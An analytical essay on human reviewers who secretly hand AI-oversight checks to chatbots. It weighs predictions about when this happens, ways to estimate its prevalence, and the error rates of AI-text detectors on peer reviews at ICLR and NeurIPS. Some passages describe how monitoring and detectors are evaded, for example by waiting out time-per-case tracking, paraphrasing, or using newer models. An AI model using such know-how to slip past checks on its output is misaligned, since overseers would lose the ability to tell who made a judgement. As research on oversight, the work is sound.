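Meyer and Rowan, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), argue that organisations adopt many formal rules because regulators, customers or the public expect them to. When the rules get in the way of daily work, organisations keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. These organisations then avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap, and rely on everyone's good faith. A child welfare service that Alter describes had seven days to complete each assessment, too little for complex cases. It invented a category of work, "Review Initial Assessment", which hid that staff were still assessing those cases. Human oversight of AI is prone to the same decoupling, since many organisations will introduce it because a law requires it.

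*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), a study of the US Army, cites an earlier finding that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. The commanders couldn't do it all, but they still had to certify that they had. Wong and Gerras found that officers who repeatedly made false certifications like this stopped seeing them as dishonest. The invented unit could be in the same position. If a proper check took 15 minutes, 50 of them would take twelve and a half hours, so a reviewer who reported 50 proper checks in an eight-hour day would be making a false report whether or not they had used a chatbot.

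Decoupling and impossible demands require different remedies. An organisation that sets an impossible quota by accident can correct it once somebody calculates that it can't be met, but one that has decoupled its oversight may prefer not to make that calculation.

### Where nurses are a poor guide

Nurses often work around a rule for the patient's sake. In the Australian study, nurses left the computer outside an infectious patient's room to avoid spreading bacteria, knowing that this made a medication error more likely. Others gave a medicine under an expired order when they couldn't get a doctor. Many felt torn between following the policy and being a good nurse. Reviewers who delegate have fewer reasons of this kind, although some may sincerely think that applicants are better off with a quick answer or that the chatbot is the better judge. It is hard to say whether this makes delegation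 rarer than nurses' workarounds, because reviewers are also further from the people they could hurt.

The barcode studies also describe the reverse of delegation to AI, because nurses who don't scan rely on their own judgement instead of a machine's check. The evidence on double checks avoids this problem but is more limited, and neither Koppel and colleagues nor Debono and colleagues measured how often second nurses signed without looking.

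Delegated judgement is also harder to see. An observer can tell whether a nurse has scanned a wristband, but a reviewer using a chatbot may appear to be reading a screen and typing as usual, and the chatbot may be on a phone in the reviewer's lap. Colleagues and managers may not know unless the reviewer tells them. Asking people directly may not reveal it either, since some of the Australian nurses denied using workarounds that the researchers had routinely observed.

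### Seven predictions

The predictions below apply to reviewers who have access to a chatbot but are forbidden to delegate their judgments to it. To test these predictions, an organisation needs a measure of delegation that works equally well in all the groups being compared. Review speed is unsuitable, for example, because a reviewer with 50 cases has to work faster than one with 25 in the same time, whether or not they use a chatbot.

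1. Delegation will increase with the caseload, and it will be most common late in a shift and just before deadlines. The Dutch results make this the best supported of the seven, despite the doubt about how much of the effect came from differences between hospitals. The invented unit could avoid that doubt by choosing half its reviewers at random and giving them 25 cases a day instead of 50. If both halves went on delegating equally often, the prediction would be wrong, and the unit would have to look for the cause in pay, boredom or a belief that the check is pointless.

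2. Length of service will be a poor guide to who delegates. New reviewers may want help because they are unsure, while long-serving ones may feel they know which checks matter, and the hospital evidence doesn't clearly favour either group. Familiarity with chatbots probably matters more, because people can only use a workaround they can think of. A large gap between new and long-serving reviewers with the same caseload and similar experience of chatbots would refute this. Unless someone finds such a gap, it makes little sense to aim precautions only at newcomers.

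3. Delegation will be most common where reviewers must write reasons that few people read. If a check ends in a single click, a reviewer who wants to avoid the work can simply click, and a chatbot only adds effort. Once the form demands a paragraph, the chatbot becomes the easy way to fill it. Alter describes call-centre staff who had to complete every field before they could quote a price for insurance, and who typed in dummy data to get through. The prediction matters because an organisation may well add a box for reasons in order to prove that a person was involved. It rests more on reasoning than on data, but it is easy to test by requiring reasons for a random half of cases. It fails if reviewers examine those cases more carefully and delegate them no more often than the rest.

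4. Where quotas are heavy, many line managers will suspect delegation and say nothing. Nurses in the Australian study believed that managers tacitly expected them to break certain policies and "turned a blind eye", but would not support them if something went wrong. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk found no case in which managers had openly agreed to let people work around a rule about the process, and suggest that managers may simply have changed the rule instead. When a law imposes the check, a manager can't change it, which leaves silence as the convenient choice. Mercor's dismissals and ICML's enforcement of its ban point the other way. Both had strong reasons to act, however, since Mercor's customer was paying for human ratings and ICML had promised some authors reviews without AI. If the line managers in cases that come to light mostly turn out to have had no idea, or to have reported their suspicions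 or asked for a lower quota, the prediction is wrong.

5. Delegation will cluster in teams, and people who join a team will pick up its habits. Debono and colleagues' 2013 review found that nurses pass workarounds on informally, particularly from senior to junior staff, and nurses who moved between wards in the Australian study said that they followed each ward's way of doing things. A small unit can't learn much from clustering alone. As an illustration, if the 40 reviewers worked in five teams of eight and the six delegators were scattered at random, three or more of them would land in the same team about 40% of the time, and four or more about 5% of the time. A shared caseload could also produce clusters without anyone copying anyone. People who change teams offer a better test. If they keep their old habits whatever their new colleagues do, delegation isn't spreading in this way, perhaps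 because it is so easy to hide.

6. Delegation will outlast the rush that started it. Alter describes a factory where engineers got round early problems with a new grinding machine by installing a temporary manual procedure. Operators came to depend on it and stopped the engineers from removing it, so the factory never got the full benefit of the machine. A reviewer who starts using a chatbot during a backlog may likewise see no reason to stop when the backlog clears, and may by then have lost some of the skill or patience that the check needs. The prediction is wrong if delegation falls back to its earlier level within a few months of the caseload doing so. If it is right, an organisation that expects a temporary surge would do better to extend its deadlines at the start than to cut the caseload later.

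7. Monitoring that looks only at outward signs, such as time per case or style of writing, will change how reviewers delegate more than how much they do it. The evidence here is mixed. In Alter's theory, a greater risk of getting caught makes a workaround less attractive, and Debono and colleagues' 2013 review lists compliance checks among the things that slow the spread of workarounds. But people also adapt to what the monitor measures. At one of the Australian hospitals, the computer showed an alert for overdue medicines beside the patient's name, where colleagues could see it, and nurses took it as a sign of personal failure. One workaround that the researchers observed was to mark the medicine as "delayed", which removed the alert without getting the medicine to the patient any sooner. Reviewers who know that their employer tracks time per case can leave each case open for ten minutes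 while the chatbot's answer waits in another window. Suppose the invented unit starts to track time and the average rises from four minutes to ten. If the reviewers then catch many more of the system's errors, the monitoring has worked and the prediction is wrong. If they catch no more than before, the unit has probably only taught them to wait.

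## Estimate how common it is before looking for individuals

Most of these predictions compare groups, such as reviewers with 25 cases a day and reviewers with 50. To test them, an organisation needs to know roughly what share of each group delegates, but not who does. It makes sense to estimate this first, because it can be done without accusing anyone and gives people less reason to hide. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, note that when software can trace AI text to one person, people paraphrase it to escape detection, which spoils the measurement. They argue that many regulatory goals need only a figure for the whole population.

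The estimate also determines how much to trust a later flag. In the earlier example, the unit had six delegators, and 38% of the people the test flagged were innocent. With only one delegator, about 80% would be innocent, and with 20, about 10% would be. The right response also depends on the number, since one delegator may only need a conversation, while 20 would suggest that something is wrong with the job.

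Managers' impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a review of 107 studies which concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much unapproved technology their companies use.

### Asking people directly

The simplest method is an anonymous survey. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, including 32,352 employees, between November 2024 and January 2025. Forty-four percent said they had used AI at work in ways that broke their organisation's policies (13% rarely, 31% sometimes or more often). In addition, 61% said they had avoided revealing their use of AI in their work (19% rarely, 42% sometimes or more often), and 55% said they had presented AI-generated content as their own.

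Hiding AI use at work is therefore common, but these figures don't show how many people delegate an oversight duty. An employee who uploads customer data to a public chatbot may break a policy without delegating any judgement, and one who doesn't mention that AI polished an email counts as having avoided revealing AI use. It's also unclear whether the 44% includes the 27% of employees who said they never intentionally used AI at work. Gillespie and colleagues write of employees "who use AI", and if the 44% leaves out those who don't, the share of all employees is nearer 32%. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), an older and much smaller survey, found that 112 of 180 chatbot users (62%) had used one secretly, but it too covered any kind of task.

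People also under-report what they are ashamed of or could be punished for. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) collects studies that compare people's answers with records of what they did. In a study of Ugandan businesses, 85% of tax evaders denied evading tax. If the six delegators in the invented unit were equally reluctant, only one would admit delegating. Anonymity reduces the fear of punishment or of other people's opinion, provided that reviewers believe their answers are anonymous, but it helps less with people who don't want to admit the behaviour to themselves.

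Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for this kind of denial about AI use. In July and August 2025 they paid 250 people on two crowdsourcing platforms, Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to answer a survey about drones, and recorded their copying and pasting. At the end they asked participants whether they had used AI, promising that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. All 150 people on Prolific said no, although five had copied and pasted in ways that suggested a chatbot. In the main Mechanical Turk group, 19 of 49 people admitted using AI, and another 22 denied it despite similar signs. Xu and Malkin had no proof of who had used a chatbot, so some of those denials may have been true.

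Another approach is to ask people about their colleagues. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* describes a study by Ling, Kale and Imas in which about 60% of students said they used AI, but they estimated their peers' use at about 90%. Other students, asked to explain the gap, mostly cited shame and a fear of looking incompetent. But the students may have under-reported their own use, overestimated their peers', or both, as the public broadcaster KQED notes. In a workplace, one well-known case can also inflate the estimate, because if everybody in the unit knows about one delegator, all 39 colleagues can truthfully say they know somebody who does it.

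A direct survey is still worth running because it is cheap and gives a rough minimum for how common the practice is. The question should specify the act and the period, such as "In the past two weeks, did you ask a chatbot whether to approve a case?" A question about "using AI" would also count people who only used it to polish their writing.

### Asking in a way that hides each answer

In randomised response, which Warner introduced in 1965, each reviewer privately flips a coin. Reviewers who get heads answer the question truthfully, and those who get tails say yes whatever the truth is. A yes then proves nothing about the person who gave it, but the organisation knows the coin's odds, so it can estimate how many yeses the coin produced and subtract them.

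Han and Hashimoto give the general formula. Suppose a delegator says yes with probability $\pi_1$ and an innocent reviewer with probability $\pi_0$, and $\bar{H}$ is the share of all reviewers who say yes. The estimated share of delegators is

$$\hat{\lambda}=\frac{\bar{H}-\pi_0}{\pi_1-\pi_0}.$$

With the coin, $\pi_1$ is 1 and $\pi_0$ is 0.5. In the invented unit, all six delegators would say yes, and so would the roughly 17 of the other 34 who got tails. That makes 23 yeses out of 40, or 57.5%, so the estimate is (0.575 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 15%, which matches the true rate of 6 in 40.

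The estimate is imprecise because 34 coins often don't split evenly, and each extra yes moves it by five percentage points. About 95% of the time, it would fall between −14% and 44%. Even if nobody in the unit delegated, 23 or more people would say yes about one time in five. All this uncertainty comes from the coins, since everyone in the unit has answered. An organisation would need about 1,300 reviewers to reduce the margin to five points either way.

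A less protective design gives a more precise estimate. If reviewers rolled a die and gave the automatic yes only on a six, the range would narrow to roughly 2–28%. But a reviewer who said yes would then have about a 51% chance of being a delegator, up from 26% with the coin, and some reviewers would work that out. Repeating the coin survey every week also weakens reviewers' protection if anyone can link the answers, because an innocent reviewer would say yes ten times in a row only about once in a thousand.

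A list experiment hides each reviewer's answer in a count. The organisation randomly splits its reviewers into two halves and gives one half a list of harmless statements, such as "I own a pet". The other half gets the same list plus the sensitive statement. Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. In an example from Bursztyn and colleagues, the average count is 1.8 without the sensitive statement and 2.3 with it, so the sensitive statement is true of about half the people. With 20 reviewers in each half of the invented unit, and three harmless statements that are each true of half the reviewers, the margin of error would be about 56 percentage points either way. Better-chosen statements would reduce it, but probably not enough to make the method useful for 40 people.

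Larger organisations could overcome the noise, but they would still depend on people following the instructions. An earlier meta-analysis cited by Bursztyn and colleagues found that randomised response raised admissions of stigmatised behaviour by 11 points on average. Some of these could have been false admissions by confused respondents, and the results of studies that can check this are discouraging. In the Ugandan tax study, about 18% of admissions in a list experiment were false, compared with 5% when researchers asked directly. In another experiment, fewer than 23% of participants trusted randomised response to keep them anonymous, although most said they understood it.

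Honest reviewers may also refuse to say yes because it feels like a confession. If five of the 17 who got tails in the invented unit said no, the estimate would drop from 15% to −10%. In a unit this small, randomised response would probably damage trust more than it would improve the estimate.

Han and Hashimoto propose getting similar protection without questioning anyone, by using a watermark, a statistical signal that a language model leaves in its text. A secret key sorts every possible response into green or red, and the model produces green ones slightly more often than it otherwise would. One green review is weak evidence about its author, but an excess of green across many reviews shows roughly how many came from the model. In one test with only 100 essays, the typical error was about 11 percentage points. The method works only if the chatbot's provider adopts it, and it would count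 reviews the chatbot polished as well as those it wrote.

### Correcting a detector's count

An organisation that already has written reviews can run a text detector over all of them, preferably after removing the names. The share it flags will be wrong, because the detector misses some AI-written reviews and flags some innocent ones. If the organisation knows both error rates, it can correct the count:

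$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{flagged share}-\text{false positive rate}}{\text{true positive rate}-\text{false positive rate}}$$

This is the randomised-response formula, with the detector's error rates in place of the coin's probabilities. In the earlier example, the test flagged 8 of the 40 reviewers, or 20%. The corrected estimate is (0.200 − 0.088) / (0.833 − 0.088), or 15%.

Counting reviews instead of reviewers gives much more data. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram, a commercial detector, on peer reviews. It caught 98.3% of reviews that an AI wrote without a person's opinions, and wrongly labelled as AI-generated 3.1% of reviews that a person wrote and an AI polished. Suppose these rates held in the invented unit, the six delegators pasted in the chatbot's reasons, and the other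 34 reviewers all used AI to polish their own. The detector would flag about 348 of the day's 2,000 reviews, or 17.4%, and the correction would bring this back to 15%. If the detector's errors were independent, chance would move the result by less than a percentage point either way, but one reviewer's style may trigger many errors.

Wrong error rates distort the estimate more. If the detector actually flagged 6% of this unit's polished reviews, a correction based on 3.1% would give an estimate of almost 18%, and collecting more reviews wouldn't fix the error. The unit could reduce this risk by measuring the rates on its own material. Reviews from before chatbots existed would give the false positive rate for unaided writing. The unit could have chatbots write some reviews and polish others to measure the other rates.

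Even a perfect correction would miss delegators who put the chatbot's verdicts into their own words. If three of the six did so, the corrected figure would be about 7.5%, half the true share.

### Were 21% of ICLR's reviews AI-generated?

The best-known estimate for peer review comes from Pangram Labs, which sells the AI-text detector used to make it. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the detector classed 15,899 of the public reviews for ICLR 2026, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a check, Emi ran the detector on ICLR's reviews from 2022, and it classed none of them as fully AI-generated.

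Saha and colleagues think the 21% is probably too high, partly because the detector flags some polished reviews. The correction formula shows how much this could raise the estimate. Each row below uses a different assumption about the reviews that weren't fully AI-generated.

| The other reviews were | Share of them flagged | Corrected share of fully AI-generated reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All written without AI | 0% | 21.4% |
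| All polished with AI | 3.1% | 18.8% |
| All polished with the model whose text Pangram flagged most often | 5.5% | 16.7% |
| Half written without AI, half carelessly polished | 10% | 12.5% |

Ordinary polishing therefore can't explain much of the 21%. Even if all the other reviewers had polished their reviews, about 19% would still be fully AI-generated. Careless polishing matters more, because the AI sometimes adds points of its own when reviewers attach the paper or don't tell it to preserve the content. Pangram labelled around 20% of such reviews as AI-generated. But for the last row to hold, about four in ten of all ICLR reviews would have to be polished this way, which seems high.

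The bigger dispute is over reviews that an AI expanded from a person's notes. Saha and colleagues simulated these by reducing human reviews to their main points, about 163 words on average, and having language models expand those into reviews of about 679 words. Pangram labelled 92.6% of these as AI-generated, almost as high a share as for reviews the AI wrote alone. The 21% could therefore mean that 21% of reviews were fully AI-generated and none came from notes, that 12% were fully generated and 10% came from notes, or that nearly 23% came from notes and none were fully generated. The correction can't distinguish between these possibilities because the detector flags both kinds of review at nearly the same rate.

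A reviewer who writes down the main strengths and weaknesses has made at least part of the judgement. Saha and colleagues took their notes from finished reviews, so a person had already thought each paper through. But in practice, a reviewer might skim the paper, type "novel, weak experiments" and let the AI find the reasons, which is much closer to delegation.

Emi argues that reviewers outsourced their judgement to AI, because reviews with more AI text gave higher scores. If reviewers had used AI only to express their own opinions, Emi would expect the scores to be the same. But this compares averages across different papers and reviewers, and generous or hurried reviewers may use AI more. Differences between reviewers could also still explain the gap that Sharma and colleagues found, even though they compared reviews of the same paper.

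The 21% may also include reviews that followed the rules. ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, and some of the 15,899 reviews may have come with a disclosure. Emi notes, however, that having a model write the entire review could breach the conference's code of ethics. Because the 21% is a share of reviews and one person may have written several, it can't be used as the share of reviewers who delegate.

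An earlier study by Liang and colleagues, which Saha and colleagues cite, estimated that AI had substantially modified 6.5–16.9% of the review text at four conferences in 2023 and 2024. This estimate and the ICLR figure measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how fast AI use has grown. The ICLR figure suggests that AI wrote most of the text in about a fifth of the reviews, but nobody knows in how many of those it also judged the paper.

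### Crowd workers

*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives an early estimate of AI use among crowd workers. The researchers paid people on Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They trained a detector on human and ChatGPT summaries for the same task, then applied it to 46 summaries that 44 workers wrote around 1 June 2023. It classed 21 (46%) as AI-written, or 15 (33%) at a stricter threshold. Because the sample was small, the 95% intervals were wide, at 31% to 61% and 20% to 45%.

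Veselovsky and colleagues also recorded keystrokes to check the detector. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the detector classed all five as human, which is reassuring but a very small test. The researchers had also chosen a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so their estimate of AI use was likely higher than the rate for most crowd work at the time.

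The 33–46% estimate is out of date, and later results vary too much to replace it with a single number. When Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in 2025, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. They flagged anyone who seemed to have used AI to compose or tidy at least one written answer. The Prolific figure is based on four people out of 50, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. On Mechanical Turk, about 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some of them were working together.

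Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI use in their data. This is weak evidence of how many workers use AI, since one obvious case is enough for a researcher to answer yes, and others may have missed it or never looked. People who were worried about the problem were also more likely to take part. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

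Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that crowdsourcing can survive only if researchers stop treating it as a quick way to collect or validate data. They say it may still work for short, meaningful tasks with fair pay, but suggest considering a laboratory or supervised online sessions when a study depends on people's own views. The same advice could apply to organisations that buy human ratings in bulk, because they usually can't see how the raters work.

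### Settings with no estimate

Estimates exist for peer review and crowd work partly because researchers can easily get the text. ICLR publishes its reviews, and anyone can hire crowd workers. There appear to be no published estimates of undisclosed delegation among auditors, doctors who confirm a diagnostic program's findings, officials who review automated decisions, or people who approve the actions of AI agents. For the professional raters who train AI models, the evidence consists of dismissals and colleagues' impressions, which don't give a rate. General workplace surveys include people in some of these jobs, but Gillespie and colleagues didn't ask in theirs whether anyone had given AI a check that a person was supposed to make.

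Many of these checks end in a click or a score, so a text detector has no text to analyse. An organisation would have to rely on surveys, records of how people work, or tests with known errors. It also can't safely use a figure from crowd work, because the same survey found rates ten times as high on one platform as on the other. Until it has its own estimate, it would do better to work out what a flag would mean at several rates, as with the 1, 6 and 20 delegators above.

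## Screen written reviews with AI-text detectors

If reviewers give written reasons, an organisation can run a text detector on each review to look for ones an AI wrote. Errors matter more here than in an estimate for a whole unit, because each false positive implicates a particular reviewer. The harm depends on which texts the detector gets wrong and whether the organisation's rule allows reviewers to produce such texts.

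### How detectors work

One kind of detector measures how predictable the wording is. A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word, so its text tends to look predictable to another language model. The simplest detector of this kind, log-likelihood, gives a text of $n$ words the score

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a scoring model gives each word after reading the words before it. The closer the score is to zero, the more predictable the text and the likelier it is that an AI wrote it. Fast-DetectGPT compares the words in the text with alternatives that a model might have chosen, and Binoculars compares the probabilities from two related models. Each produces a number, and the user has to pick the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written.

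People can write predictably too, especially in a second language. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several detectors on academic texts from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have influenced them. Three detectors that rely on predictability flagged more than 99% of the texts as AI-written, while some others flagged under 1%. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) describes an early test of seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays.

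The other kind is a trained classifier, a neural network trained on many examples of human and AI text to tell them apart. The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero work this way, and label a text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human". Pangram splits longer texts into windows and gives each one a label, a score for the amount of AI assistance and a confidence level, according to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026).

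Detector scores are easy to misread. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" might mean the probability that an AI wrote the text, the probability that the author used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks like AI. In the version of Pangram that NeurIPS used in 2026, the overall score was the percentage of text windows that the detector flagged, so a paper could score 100% even if a person had written part of every window.

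### Five detectors and 50,156 reviews

Saha and colleagues ran the most thorough test of AI-text detectors on peer reviews. They took 3,499 reviews that people had written by 2017 and had language models produce others for the same papers, with varying amounts of human input. Some models got only the paper and instructions, some expanded the main points of a human review, and some only polished a human review. The team also ran another 2,000 reviews through a rewriting tool, which made the AI-written ones harder to detect.

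The table shows the share of reviews that each detector classified as AI-written. The AI-assisted reviews come from the harder part of the dataset, which used newer models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more varied prompts.

| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote it without a person's opinions | 98.3% | 95.8% | about 70% |
| An AI expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% |
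| A person wrote it and an AI polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| A person wrote it without AI | 0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Fast-DetectGPT was the best of the three open detectors. It caught nearly all the AI-written reviews from two older models and about seven in ten of those in the harder set. On that harder set, Log-likelihood caught fewer than half and Binoculars about a fifth. Saha and colleagues had set the thresholds for all three so strictly that they flagged none of a sample of human reviews. This prevented the mass false positives described above but let many AI-written reviews through.

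Pangram's 0% may slightly understate its false positive rate, because its training data could have included these old reviews. But other evidence also suggests that it rarely flags unaided writing. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026), the maker's own account of a newer version, gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%. In an outside check, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period.

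AI-text detectors can mislabel human-written reviews as AI-generated when a model has only polished them. Saha and colleagues confirmed by hand that the flagged reviews had gained no new technical content. Pangram's error rate ranged from 0.5% for reviews polished by GPT-5 to 5.5% for those polished by Qwen3, and GPTZero's from 1.3% to 9.2% for the same models. Translation causes similar errors. When Saha and colleagues translated human reviews into Chinese and back, Pangram labelled 1.1% or 4.5% of them "AI", depending on the order in which they used two translation programs. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that AI translations are outside the documented scope of Pangram 4.1, so an organisation can't rely on it for reviews that were drafted in another language and translated by AI.

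*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports much higher rates. Pangram flagged 64% of abstracts from 2013 to 2015 after an AI had lightly edited them, and GPTZero flagged 38%, although neither had flagged any of the originals. That study counted any score above 0.5 as a flag, whereas Saha and colleagues counted only the label "AI", which may explain much of the difference. Anyone quoting a detector's false positive rate should say what counted as a flag.

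If an AI adds its own points while polishing a review, and the reviewer submits them without checking them, the reviewer has delegated a small part of the judgement, perhaps without noticing. Saha and colleagues found that a generous word limit makes such additions more likely, because a model may write up to the limit. In one of their examples, the AI added a criticism to a reviewer's comments that a design choice "seems somewhat arbitrary".

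### Why having the paper helped so little

Anyone screening reviews also has the paper under review, which the AI probably read before writing. Saha and colleagues tried two ways of using that paper to detect AI-written reviews.

They first measured how predictable each review was to a model given the paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion. This raised the share of AI-written reviews that Fast-DetectGPT caught from 72.1% to 75.3% for the simplest prompts, but it also raised the share of polished reviews that it wrongly flagged from 4.6% to 9.5%. False flags probably increased because every review repeats some of the paper's terms and claims, so giving the model these sections makes honest reviews more predictable too.

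They then had language models write 45 reviews of each paper and measured how closely the review being tested resembled them. On average, reviews with more AI involvement resembled them more closely. But the groups overlapped so much that a classifier using these similarities wrongly flagged 4–8% of polished reviews and 2–4% of unaided ones. An honest expert and a chatbot may both notice that a paper's experiments are weak. The overlap could be even greater in the invented unit, where a case might have only one or two sound reasons for refusal.

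A classifier trained specifically on peer reviews looked more promising when tested on reviews from models represented in its training data. It caught at least 99.9% of the AI-assisted reviews that went beyond polishing and wrongly flagged only 1.4% of the polished ones. When Saha and colleagues left Qwen3 out of the training data, the classifier wrongly flagged 11.5% of the reviews that Qwen3 had polished.

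### Why a total ban is easier to enforce

Pangram is good at separating unaided writing from everything else, which is what a detector has to do to enforce a total ban on AI. If the rule allows AI only for polishing, the detector has to separate polished writing from AI writing instead, and when Pangram makes errors on this task, it wrongly flags people who obeyed the rule.

At a large conference, even a small false positive rate can produce many wrongful accusations. NeurIPS received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. Saha and colleagues calculate that if all of these reviews followed the rules, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 75 wrongful accusations and a rate of 3% would produce 2,250. The second figure assumes that every reviewer used AI for polishing. If only a third did, there would still be about 750 wrongful accusations. Under a total ban on AI use, polished reviews would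 break the rules, so flagging them would not be a false accusation.

A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem for ordinary detectors. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) tested three ordinary detectors of their own on the harder reviews from Saha and colleagues' dataset. With thresholds raised so that at most 1% of polished reviews were flagged, the best detector caught only 12% of the AI-written ones.

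An organisation with a ban still has to decide whether to act on the label "Mixed". If it acts only on "AI", it will miss most polished reviews. If it acts on "Mixed" too, GPTZero misses only 10.5% of them, although Pangram still misses 74.7%. But acting on "Mixed" also raises the risk of accusing people who used no AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both detectors rarely labelled essays from before ChatGPT "AI", but that counting "Mixed" as well made Pangram's false positive rate much higher. When Saha and colleagues accepted every Grammarly suggestion on 100 human reviews, Pangram labelled 11 of them "Mixed" and none "AI". A ban that exempts spelling checkers, as ICML's does, is therefore safer to enforce on the label "AI" alone.

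This would make the ban somewhat unfair, since conscientious reviewers would stop polishing their reviews with AI while others kept doing it without consequences. Saha and colleagues also warn that a ban mostly catches careless people and pushes determined ones to hide their AI use better.

ICLR avoided some of these difficulties in 2026 by using detectors only to choose which papers and reviews to examine more closely. It said it would penalise reviewers only if senior reviewers found concrete problems, such as false claims or references to papers that don't exist. This protects people whose polished reviews look AI-written. But a reviewer who submits a competent AI-written review is unlikely to be penalised, because the policy punishes bad reviewing rather than delegation.

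A newer type of classifier may eventually make it possible to enforce rules that allow AI only for polishing. Huang and colleagues trained detectors to recognise polished text as a separate category. On the same benchmark, the version that reads an image of the page labelled 96.5–98% of the AI-written reviews as AI, but only 0.2–0.4% of the polished ones. At 0.4%, 75,000 polished reviews would still lead to 300 wrongful accusations, though that is far fewer than 2,250.

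On real scientific papers, however, the detectors classed at most 1.1% of recent passages as polished in any month, but up to 31.1% as AI-generated. Huang and colleagues infer that people now use AI for much more than polishing. Alternatively, real polishing may involve several rounds of changes and so differ from the single rewrites they trained the detectors on. If so, the detectors might be misclassifying some polished text as AI-generated, and the 0.4% would be too low for real reviewers.

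### New models can defeat an accurate detector

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested how well detectors work as companies release new models. They used 23 models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, to reduce scientific abstracts to their key points and expand them again. The detector Pangram 3.3.2 flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts. But the share of AI rewrites it labelled human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

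The detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno trained usually worked on new models but failed suddenly when a model's vocabulary differed sharply from that of earlier ones. A detector trained on Meta's previous models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Separate detectors for each of the 23 models together caught nearly all the AI text, but they also wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts because each made different mistakes.

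Pangram 4 also detects text from recent models less reliably. Huang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each write 100 prose passages for mathematical papers. Given the plain text, Pangram 4 labelled about 22% of them "AI" or "Mixed", compared with 69% of similar passages from earlier leading models. Mathematical writing is hard for Pangram to classify, so it may do better on ordinary reviews. But the earlier models' passages were also mathematical, which suggests that the new models caused most of the drop.

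Suppose all six delegators in the invented unit paste in a chatbot's reasons. A detector that catches 98.3% would flag about 295 of their 300 reviews each day, and one that catches 22% would flag 66. Reviewers using the newest chatbot would be the most likely to escape detection. Nakajima and Mizuno recommend retesting a detector whenever a new model is released, and including older models in the tests, since people still use them.

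### Are decisions about long texts safer?

NeurIPS has used Pangram to reject papers from its position paper track, which is for papers that argue for a view. The track let authors use AI in their research but required people to write the text, with AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". According to NeurIPS (2026), the track's chairs rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review in June 2026. For another 123, they told authors to prove that people had done the substantial work or risk rejection.

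The argument for trusting these decisions is that the detector judges a paper on many windows of text. A review of about 350 words usually fits in a single window, so one error decides the result. Suppose a polished paper has 20 windows and the detector has a 3% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least half of them is about one in 12 billion.

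But one author usually writes in one style and may polish the whole paper with the same model and prompt, so the errors probably aren't independent. Careless polishing could raise the error rate for every window. At 20% per window, roughly what Saha and colleagues found for carelessly polished reviews, the chance of flagging at least half the windows rises to about one in 390. In the extreme case, where an author's style causes either every window or none to be flagged, a long paper is as likely to be wrongly flagged as a short review. Saha and colleagues say their results don't settle how strongly errors cluster within a paper.

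As a precaution, the chairs split papers into windows of about 100 words instead of the usual 250–350, so that a short passage of AI text would cause less of the paper to be marked as AI. They also ran Pangram, with its usual windows, on 159 papers from a 2022 conference that predated ChatGPT, and none reached a score of 50%. This is good evidence that authors who use no AI won't be wrongly flagged.

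The evidence is much weaker for authors who use AI only to polish their writing. The chairs took passages of about 100 words from ten papers and had GPT-5.5 edit them in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits, but with only ten passages, the true rate at which it flags such edits could be as high as one in four. The chairs published no test on whole papers written by people and polished by AI.

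The case for rejection also varied among the 178 papers:

| Pangram score | Additional grounds for rejection | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors had denied using AI or not declared it | 22 |

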